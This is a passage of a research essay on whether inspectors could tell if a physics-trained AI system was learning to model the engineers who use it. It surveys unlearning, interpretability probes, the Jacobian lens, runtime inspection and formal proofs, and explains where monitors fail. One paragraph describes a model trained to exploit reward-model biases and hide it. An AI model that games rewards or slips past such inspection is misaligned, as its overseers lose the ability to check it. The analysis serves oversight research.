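To calculate C, Peng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the new model's probability for a token and q is the original model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the original model, with the fact in the prompt, gives "Karachi" a probability of 90% and "Tokyo" 10%, but the new model gives each 50%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1),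 or about 0.51.

Peng and colleagues added the term to three of the methods. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | No fact in prompt | Fact in prompt | No fact, with new term | Fact in prompt, with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
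| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

With the RMU method and the new term, Gemma could recall almost none of the facts but used nearly all of them when they were in the prompt. The researchers trained it to do this on the same facts they tested, so the result shows only that a model can use nearly all of a set of facts it can barely recall. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use facts they couldn't recall, but without any special training, because the filter had not affected their general ability to read.

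The effect of filling a gap in a model's knowledge therefore depends on how the gap arose. A model that never learned a topic can still use a passage about it, but suppressing the topic after training may damage that ability. Whether a laboratory could use such damage to limit learning on purpose is a separate question. The physics network never learned about people, so there is no reason to expect such damage in its case.

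### Inferring traits from clues

The knowledge removed in these experiments concerned biology, medicine and fictitious people. Studies of real people test how much language models that already know a great deal about human life can learn about a particular person from what that person writes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models comments by real Reddit users and had them infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95% of the time.

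In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. The comment supplies the clue, but it identifies the city only for a reader who knows where people make hook turns. In terms of probability,

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | Melbourne) / P(clue | elsewhere)

The context shows that the clue occurred. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation comes from stored knowledge, so a system trained without human data would start with none of it.

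The same division applies to the engineers. Suppose a language model has already learned that people who skim a report ask about something plainly stated in it 60% of the time, while careful readers do so 10% of the time. If the model initially assigns equal probability to a new engineer being either, one such question raises the probability that she skims to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A second such question, about another report, raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.01), or about 97%.

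The physics network would first have to learn these two rates. Estimating a rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points (one standard error) takes 24 reports, because √(0.6 × 0.4 / 24) = 0.1. The network would need more reports from careful readers and would have to discover that dividing readers into these two groups is useful. Several months of correspondence with a whole team might provide enough material. So the high accuracy that Staab and colleagues found is poor evidence about how quickly a system with no stored knowledge of people could work out their traits.

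### Profiles that outlast a conversation

A system that works with the same people for months may not be able to keep everything they write in its context. Suppose the physics system can hold 100,000 tokens and the engineers exchange 5,000 tokens with it every day. The first day's messages will drop out after 20 working days. But if the system saves a 100-token note each day, a year of notes from 250 working days will take up 25,000 tokens, and it can read them all at once.

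A hundred notes like "Rejected, no plot on first page" contain a fairly good record of what the engineers like. But each note is a comment about a design, so searching the saved file for descriptions of people would find nothing. Some of the profile of the engineers might exist only in the activations the system computes when it reads the notes, and finding it there would take other methods.

Saving information about people is easier than making good use of it. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test containing more than 180 simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant. Each history has up to 60 conversations, over which the user's circumstances and preferences change. The model has to pick the reply that best suits the user as they are now. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, were right only about half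 the time and had particular trouble keeping up with the changes.

Newer models may well do better, and the users in this test were simulated. The models also contained a lot of knowledge about people before they processed any conversations, so the test measures only what the conversations added. Still, it suggests that a long record of a user doesn't automatically produce an accurate profile of them. A system that began with no model of people would probably be worse at detecting when an old note about an engineer was no longer true.

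The usefulness of a search tool depends on what the network can read. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use a biology abstract immediately because they already understood English and most of the surrounding science. If the physics system retrieved a psychology textbook, the text would be a long string of characters that it could barely predict. A table of past verdicts that listed the reviewer, part thickness and safety margin would be much more useful to it. The engineers might consider the textbook dangerous and hand over the table without considering its risks.

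### A fact or a skill

O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for a reader with the abstract. The passage supplied a fact, and the model already had the skill to find it and match it to one of the options. But predicting a person can require a skill that no passage spells out. A model might be given a note that an engineer thinks the bracket passed its test. A language model trained on human text could probably predict that she will skip the section on loads, because its training data includes many stories about people who act on mistaken beliefs. The physics network could store the same note and still be unable to predict what she will do.

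In one test in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the prompt described an author's given name, his father's name and his family name separately, without giving his full name. The model with the new training term put them together correctly, which goes slightly beyond looking up a fact. But this is only one example, and joining three names is far easier than reasoning about what somebody believes.

Filtering seems to remove scientific knowledge well, but researchers have had less success using it to prevent toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency to be offensive doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The ability to predict people is probably spread even more widely through human text than offensiveness is, since almost every document reflects what somebody wanted or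 believed. A filter that drops 8% of the documents could not remove it. Human-free training removes nearly all of those documents, which should leave a much deeper gap. It also removes the language that someone could most easily use to fill that gap.

Networks can learn some skills from examples in the context. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play learner picked up addition this way, and Weis and colleagues' networks learned how to respond to new partners, but in both cases training had repeatedly rewarded that kind of learning. Reasoning about false beliefs is considerably harder, and it is an open question whether examples alone could teach it to a network that had never encountered the idea.

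Researchers could get closer to an answer by adapting Rathi and Radford's method. They could use a classifier to remove every mention of what people think, know or want from a language model's training text. After training the model, they could give it stories in which a character acts on a false belief and test whether it predicts what a character does in a new story of the same kind. If its predictions improved as it was given more stories, the context would be supplying more than a fact. But some of the skill might still come from training, because beliefs affect what people do, and the remaining text would still describe many people's actions.

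## Where would a model of a person be found, in the weights or in the running state?

If, after months of correspondence, the physics network could predict what an engineer with a false belief would do next, each prediction would depend on both the running state and the weights. The running state would contain what she has been told, drawn from her letters, and the weights would contain whatever computation predicts her next move from that. Inspectors who examine the network before it is used can find only the computation. They will recognise it as part of a model of people only if it looks different from what the network uses for physics.

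Two 2025 studies of language models seem to disagree about where a model of a person would be found. One found that the ability to answer questions about people's beliefs depended heavily on a tiny fraction of the weights, which suggests that inspectors could look for those weights. The other traced the ability to a general way of looking up information.

### What inspectors can do in 2026

Inspectors can do some of the work with only the weights file and no test inputs. They can split any weight matrix into a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (5, 0) multiplies the first entry of a vector by five and writes the result to the second entry. But inspectors can't learn from this what the first entry stands for.

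They can sometimes assign a meaning to a component by working out which tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, credits this approach to Dar and colleagues. In a language model, a component that made "she", "told" and "believes" more likely would stand out. But the physics network's tokens are digits, units and symbols, so this approach could not link any of its components to such words, even if the component helped to predict people.

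The other main methods involve running the network:

| Method | What inspectors do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a small classifier to read one property from the activations | Inputs labelled for that property |
| Sparse dictionary | Find directions that recur in the activations, then interpret each one | A large and varied set of inputs |
| Attribution graph | Trace which internal features led to a particular output | The input that produced the output |
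| Ablation | Remove or overwrite a part and see what fails | A test for each ability that might fail |
| Text decoder | Have a model describe an activation in words | An input, and a model that can write |

All of these methods depend on someone having thought of the right inputs. A probe measures only the property its makers chose, and it may pick up information that the network never uses. A dictionary doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance, but inspectors usually interpret each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If they have only physics data, they could easily label a direction "slow drift in a sensor", even if it would respond just as strongly to an engineer who is gradually becoming stricter. Ablation has a similar weakness, because when inspectors remove a part and nothing fails, they may not have tested the ability it supports.

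### A very small set of weights

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want *theory of mind*. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. To pass, a language model has to complete one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam thinks it contains.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights behind this ability in 15 openly available models. For each weight, they measured how strongly a small change would affect the model's error on theory-of-mind examples by averaging the squared gradient across those examples. Without squaring, a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another would average to zero, even though the weight affects both answers.

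The researchers marked the most sensitive weights but spared those that were also important for predicting ordinary web text. Then they overwrote the marked weights with the average of the unmarked ones in the same matrix. In Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, they changed at most three weights in every 100,000. The model's average score on the tests fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and its score on questions like the one about Sam's belief fell from 66% to 32%. Overwriting randomly chosen weights had no such effect.

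There are several reasons to doubt that these weights are specifically about minds. Wu and colleagues tried about 25 different thresholds for each model and reported the one that reduced its theory-of-mind score most, which probably exaggerates the effect. Changing the weights also didn't always damage reasoning about false beliefs. The version of Llama3-8B trained to follow instructions improved from 87.5% to 96% on false beliefs about a container's contents. Its average fell because it did worse on control questions, such as those in which the container is open.

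The same change made most of the models worse at copying a passage and at answering general knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position embedding, which most current language models use to track word order. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. The sensitive weights mostly affected the parts of the queries and keys that were largest under this scheme.

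One result was that the models paid less attention to the marker at the start of the text, where attention heads often put spare attention. The match score is the product of the lengths of the query and the key and the cosine of the angle between them. At the affected positions in Llama3-8B, the average values give a score of about 21.8 before the change (12.95 × 4.22 × cos 66.5°) and about 17.7 after it (12.76 × 3.91 × cos 69.2°). The marker's score is roughly a fifth lower, and some of its attention goes to other tokens, such as commas, that shouldn't receive it.

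The score of Jamba, the only model tested that doesn't use rotary embedding, rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, describes the findings in a news release from his employer, Stevens Institute of Technology, in terms of built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words. A physics network also has to track the order of its readings, so its weights could well be equally sensitive even if it has learned nothing about minds.

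The inspectors couldn't find those weights this way in any case, because the method starts from theory-of-mind questions that the model can answer, and the physics network cannot interpret them.

### Looking up what somebody believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the computation itself. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container. For instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. (If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the right answer is "unknown".)

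According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the activations for the word "coffee", where it also keeps the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
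4. It uses "second drink" to look up the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a *lookback*. In attention terms, the labels from the question act as the query, the stored labels act as the key, and the retrieved information is the value.

The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. Another story mentions the people and containers in the opposite order and uses new drinks, and its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the last token of this other story into the model while it was processing the original.

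In Llama-3-70B, copying the activations from any layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activations must have contained the label "first drink" rather than the word "tea". A model that had merely memorised typical answers would be unlikely to produce this result.

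If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla is doing, the model performs another lookup that brings information about her into its answer about him. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookup retrieves.

Each experiment used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so the study explains how models succeed on simple stories, not how often. The researchers also analysed two other models and report that the mechanism works for another set of stories, from other researchers.

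Nothing in these lookups is specific to people. A network that is given "furnace 1 holds copper, furnace 2 holds tin" and has to output what furnace 2 holds could use the same steps. But the stories don't show whether the model also has an additional mechanism for false beliefs.

An undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), tested this more directly by giving the model Qwen2.5-14B matched prompts about beliefs and photographs. If somebody empties a full shelf, an earlier photograph still shows it full, and a person who had already left the room still believes it is full. Sahin found a group of attention heads in the model's middle layers that tracked whether an earlier representation still matched the world. These heads mattered for photographs as well as beliefs, although a photograph has no point of view.

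Two related papers state similar conclusions in their titles. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) attributes the separation to how a model routes information, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) extends the idea to other cases where language describes something apart from reality.

The evidence so far favours general machinery, and Wu and colleagues' results fit this view quite well, since the weights they found also support copying. But the thesis covers only one model, and general lookups can't be the whole explanation, because a language model also has to know that people who haven't heard the news act on what they knew before. Models learn this from human text, and none of these studies shows where they store it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that theory of mind in language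 models is functionally integrated with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Both abilities concern people, so this finding is compatible with some of the machinery being specifically social.

The physics network could have the lookups without having learned how people behave. Its training might have included something like Sahin's photographs, since an outdated temperature reading in a log also differs from the current temperature. Inspectors who found these lookups would correctly describe them as a way to retrieve stored values. They would have no reason to report machinery for modelling agents, even though the same weights could later help the network track what an engineer has been told.

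### Can training keep the two apart?

If a model would use the same machinery for physics and people, it matters where that machinery is. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what a network keeps from non-human data when it is later trained on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state according to the same rule. Here, each rule was a small neural network with random weights that took a cell and its eight neighbours as input. Every training sequence used a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the context.

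Lee and colleagues trained transformers on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text or program code. To find out which weights were responsible for the benefit, they reset some of them to random values between the two stages. Resetting the attention weights did the most harm. Resetting the MLP weights helped with web text and made little difference for code, which suggests these weights had mostly stored details of the automata.

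The trained models also had 22 times as many attention heads that could match repeated sequences as models with random weights. Induction heads depend on this matching. Random weights are a weak baseline, but the result shows that data with no people in it can produce the kind of machinery that learning from context seems to require.

Researchers disagree about how much the automata help. Lee and colleagues report that their models reached a given loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models trained on text alone, even counting the tokens spent on automata. Stern and colleagues found no such benefit at equal compute. Lee and colleagues also kept training all the weights on text, so their study doesn't show what the attention layers could have done with text if the weights had stayed fixed.

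A laboratory might try to force a separation during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that sets aside some attention heads and MLP units in every block for unwanted knowledge. Training then treats three kinds of data differently:

- When an example has the label "unwanted", only the reserved weights change.
- When an example has the label "wanted", the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
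- When an example has no label, the whole network trains normally.

At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did, but it needed 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Bringing the model's knowledge of biology back to the level of an ordinary model took retraining on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

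The method also worked well when some labels were wrong. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. Training on unlabeled Spanish text still mostly changed these reserved weights, and the leakage into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

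This could help with the technicians' comments in the physics laboratory's instrument logs. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in human language, they might absorb most of the unlabelled comments. But the method requires some labelled examples of human language first, so the laboratory would have to give up strict human-free training to use it.

Even if the method worked perfectly, the laboratory would probably remove stored knowledge of people but leave the general lookups in place. The network trains on physics examples with the reserved weights off, so everything physics requires has to be in the other weights. If physics requires matching labels and retrieving values, the network will keep that ability when the laboratory sets the reserved weights to zero, and will still be able to use it on the engineers' letters.

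### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

If the part specific to people forms during use, inspectors have to look for it in the running state. Researchers can already do this to some extent for chatbots. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype that gives access to a chatbot's internal model of its user and some control over it. Participants tried it in open-ended conversations. The researchers didn't expect perfect readings and compared the prototype to early fuel gauges, which fluctuated wildly when the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel in the tank.

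A chatbot is a relatively easy case because it has already learned from human text many ways in which people differ. Inspectors can therefore train a probe before deployment, using sample conversations with users whose traits they know. The physics network has no such categories for a probe to detect before it starts interacting with the engineers.

The study of Claude models uses a method that doesn't require inspectors to choose a category. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of each token appearing, now or later. They average this effect over 1,000 varied prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix.

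The lens can pick up things that don't appear in the model's answers. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and said the pain had gone. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the lens produced words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the end of the message. Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the readings from a comparison model without this training.

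However, a model can use information that the lens doesn't pick up. The researchers gave a model a passage about past events and had it predict the next word. Its prediction was in the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the readings. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear, although the passage was the same. Similarly, a system might use an engineer's habits in every design it sends her without any sign of those habits in the readings.

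The readings come from a small part of the activations, which accounted for at most 10% of the variation in any layer. This part seems to be especially important to what a model can report. In one test, the model was asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, while the researchers tried to swap in a different one. Swapping only this part of the concept put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held about 93% of the variation, did so in 5%. The researchers warn that routine computations can bypass this part and that concepts without a one-word name may not show up in it. They don't claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

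That last problem would be severe for the physics network, because its vocabulary has no word for an engineer and the prompts used to build the lens would presumably contain only physics. At best, the inspectors would get a list of numbers and symbols that they would naturally interpret as being about brackets.

Even for a chatbot, a reading can depend on when in the conversation it is taken. According to the same study, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models store a person's name or traits in one format while the person is being discussed and in a different format afterwards. A probe trained on the engineer who is currently writing might miss what the model has stored about a colleague discussed earlier.

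### Concepts that form during use

A language model can also rearrange its representations to suit the context. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) shows this with familiar words. The researchers placed the words on a grid, a ring or a pattern of hexagons, in positions unrelated to their meanings. They then gave a model a long list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. With enough context, the model's activations for the words came to reflect the layout.

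One way to measure this is to add up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose three words stand in a row, and a single number represents each one. If the numbers are 0, 3 and 1 at first, the total is

(0 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 13

If they later become 0, 1 and 2, the total falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Giving every word the same number would reduce the total to zero, so researchers also check that words far apart in the layout have activations that are far apart.

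The layout appeared only in the prompt, so an inspector who had examined the weights beforehand could not have found it. A map of who reviews whose work on the engineers' team might form in a similar way, from the order in which their messages arrive. The models in this experiment had all learned from human text, but the layouts had nothing to do with people.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that the layouts appear in the activations, but finds that models often can't use them flexibly in other tasks. In some cases, the layout appeared early in the context and then deteriorated. So if inspectors find a map of the team in the physics network, they can't assume that the network can use it to persuade or deceive anyone.

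Representations that change during use are a problem for any probe trained beforehand. A simple probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose the inspectors train one on thermostat data to detect goals, and its numbers are (1, 0, 0), so it uses only the first entry. Months later, the network represents an engineer who trusts her colleagues as (0.2, 1, 3) and one who checks everything herself as (0.2, 1, −3). The probe gives 0.2 for both. A probe with the numbers (0, 0, 1) would give 3 for the first and −3 for the second, but nobody could have trained it for this purpose before the network had represented any engineers.

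The old probe could also mislead the inspectors by responding to something new. If the network comes to use the same direction for a thermostat's set temperature and for the safety margin an engineer prefers, the probe will respond to both, and the inspectors will think the network is processing a thermostat even when it is processing the engineer's preference.

### Inspecting the system while it works

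The obvious remedy is to inspect the running state repeatedly, and inspectors can do this without saving all of it. As long as the weights don't change, they can save just the messages, which take up less than a megabyte for a context of 100,000 tokens, and run them through the network again. This will produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. In a network with 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer for each token, saving the activations themselves at two bytes per value would take about 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 130 gigabytes for the same context.

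The inspectors now have real correspondence from the engineers, which they lacked before the system went into use. They can label each message with its author, or with whether she had heard that a bracket passed its test, and train new probes on these labels. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues probed language models for representations of belief in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, and used control tasks to rule out other explanations for their results.

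Such controls would be essential here, because a probe that reads 8,192 values can almost always fit forty verdicts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Inspectors have to test the probe on designs it wasn't trained on. If half the verdicts are acceptances, a useless probe has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten new designs right. If the inspectors train a separate probe for each of the 80 layers and report the best one, the chance of at least one perfect score by luck rises to about 7.5%, assuming the layers' results are independent.

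The inspectors can also adapt Prakash and colleagues' method, which doesn't require a probe. Suppose a bracket failed its test. They could prepare two versions of the correspondence that differ in one message, in which a colleague tells the engineer either that the bracket failed or, mistakenly, that it passed. They could then copy activations from the system's run on one version into its run on the other and see whether its prediction of what she will read changes.

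The prediction might change only because of the word "passed". To rule this out, they could send the same message to a different engineer who never talks to her. If the system represents what she has been told, its prediction about her should change when the message goes to her but not when it goes to the other engineer. The system would pass this test if it had learned to keep a separate record for each person, even if no direction in its activations corresponded to the word "belief".

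The test is difficult in practice because the system produces designs and doesn't normally predict what anyone will read. The inspectors would have to look for a subtler effect, such as whether the system moves a warning about loads to the first page when it has reason to expect her to skip that section. They could easily miss an effect they hadn't thought to look for.

Running months of messages through the network again for every test also takes a lot of compute. A reading such as the Jacobian lens takes only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so inspectors could apply it to everything and save the slower tests for suspicious cases. With the physics network, though, they would have trouble telling which readings were suspicious.

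How often they repeat the inspection matters too. If they check on Fridays, the system could learn something about an engineer on Monday and use it in four days of designs. When they find a model of her, they can remove it without retraining by deleting the messages and notes that produced it. But those include her verdicts on earlier designs, which the system needs for its work. If she keeps reviewing designs, the system can also learn the same things about her again.

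## What can be proved about later behaviour from the weights?

If the inspectors could prove in advance that no correspondence would ever lead the network to model an engineer, they wouldn't need to keep inspecting it. Such a proof is conceivable because the network's response to an input depends only on the input, the weights and any random numbers it uses, and the inspectors have the weights.

### The form of a guarantee

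A guarantee about a fixed network has this form:

*For every context in a set S, the system with weights w has property P.*

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes how software that checks networks usually works. The software takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. It returns "no" if some input that meets the condition produces an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise.

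The weights determine the response to each context, but not which contexts will arise, so the inspectors have to choose S themselves. Suppose they fix a list of forty designs, and the engineers can reply to each one only with "accepted" or "rejected". There are 2⁴⁰ possible lists of verdicts, or about 1.1 trillion. A cluster that could run the network on a million lists a second would get through them all in about 13 days. The inspectors could then guarantee, for instance, that the first page of the forty-first design is the same whatever the verdicts were. But the guarantee would not apply if an engineer added a comment, because S contains no lists with comments.

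With ordinary text, S is far too large for this. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every context is 1,000 tokens long, the number of contexts is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

There are more contexts than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no computer will ever check them one at a time. A proof has to use the network's structure to cover a great many of them at once.

### Proofs that use structure

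The simplest method calculates the range of a unit's possible outputs from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if a unit computes 2x − y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, one calculation shows that the output lies between −1 and 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

These ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose one part of a network computes x, a number between 0 and 1, another computes −x, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 0, but a proof that keeps only the range of each part must allow for any combination, so it can show only that the sum is between −1 and 1. In a deep network, each overestimate makes the next one worse, and the final range may be so wide that it rules nothing out, which researchers call a vacuous bound.

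In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get tighter bounds by first working out how a network does its task. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies what it attends to.

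There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also check every one. Their proofs that needed less computation relied on shortcuts. For example, because attention averages over the list, the network must be right about the list 7, 60, 23, 12 if it is right about every list that contains 60 as its maximum, ends in 12, and has either 7 or 23 as its only other number. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers.

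| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar cases and assume the worst in each group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| A similar proof with a cruder bound on the errors | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but does not rule out the network being wrong on 790,000 lists. The inspectors need more than high average accuracy, because the contexts they worry about could all be among the exceptions. The last row has the same problem as the sum of x and −x, because Gross and colleagues knew that the errors in their approximations were small, but not how they combined, so they had to assume the worst case.

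Later work has extended these proofs only a little. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP of a one-layer transformer that does clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2). They found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and used this to try to bound the MLP's behaviour without checking every input.

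Both groups had to work out their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary covering several layers. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave useful bounds on individual MLP layers, but its bound on the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

Other researchers have reached larger models by making S much smaller. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified that some attention heads in the 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 keep attending most to the same token when the numbers representing the text change slightly. But the changes were typically only 3% to 7% of the distance between a token and its nearest neighbour, so each S contained only one actual text. On the larger version,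 the method certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined whether the features in a sparse dictionary would stay the same when any of the words in a text could be replaced with synonyms. In one example, replacing a single word in a request about growing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture. Existing verifiers can't handle a full language model, so they treated each layer separately. Even after retraining a GPT-2 dictionary for the purpose, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of its 20 strongest features under such changes.

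The inspectors might settle for an estimate instead of a proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) of the Alignment Research Center found a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 for the same computing budget, with a larger advantage for rare outcomes.

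These networks had random weights, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on trained ones. The method also requires an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which the laboratory could provide for its physics simulators but nobody could write for the engineers' letters.

### Adding a memory

A system that can save and retrieve notes has no fixed limit on how much it can take into account. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, can simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to an external memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. A universal one can run any program written on its tape.

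In each cycle, a short piece of ordinary software takes a prompt from memory, inserts the symbol from the current square and sends the result to the model. The model's reply gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next prompt to use, and the software saves all three without ever changing the model's weights.

The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the model receives at most 30 different prompts. Schuurmans proved that the simulation was exact by checking the model's answer to each one. This guarantee covers computations of any length, and it was possible because the software limits the model to so few prompts. But it establishes only that the model follows the machine's rules, and what the machine computes also depends on what is on the tape.

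Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved something similar about prompts in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They designed a single transformer that can compute any function a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program, and the transformer carries it out by writing down each step. An inspector could completely and correctly describe these weights as an interpreter for programs and still not know what the transformer would compute. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the precision it needs grows with the length of the computation.

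Researchers disagree about whether a model needs external memory to be computationally universal. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that it doesn't, if it can keep writing without limit. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers of a fixed size. But in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't even evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. In their version of a transformer, rounding eventually makes the signals for different positions repeat, and very small attention weights become zero. These results presumably idealise transformers in different ways.

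The disagreement matters little for the engineers' system, which does save notes. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, for any Turing machine, somebody could build an equivalent system from fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools. But their proofs, like the earlier ones about prompts, rely on specially designed prompts or weights, so they don't show that a network trained on physics would run a program hidden in an engineer's letter.

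### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 is relevant to any system that can run any program. It covers properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever predicts an engineer's verdict. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof is by contradiction, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies it to AI. Suppose the inspectors had a checker that could always determine whether a program would ever predict a verdict. Take any program M that predicts no verdicts, and write a new program that runs M and then predicts a verdict. The new program predicts a verdict only if M finishes, so the checker could determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs,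 so no such checker can exist.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that alignment is undecidable for systems that can run any program. This is right if it means no single method can verify alignment for all such systems. But the inspectors have only one network to check, and some programs are easy to verify. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints zero will never predict a verdict. A laboratory could also build only systems it knows how to verify.

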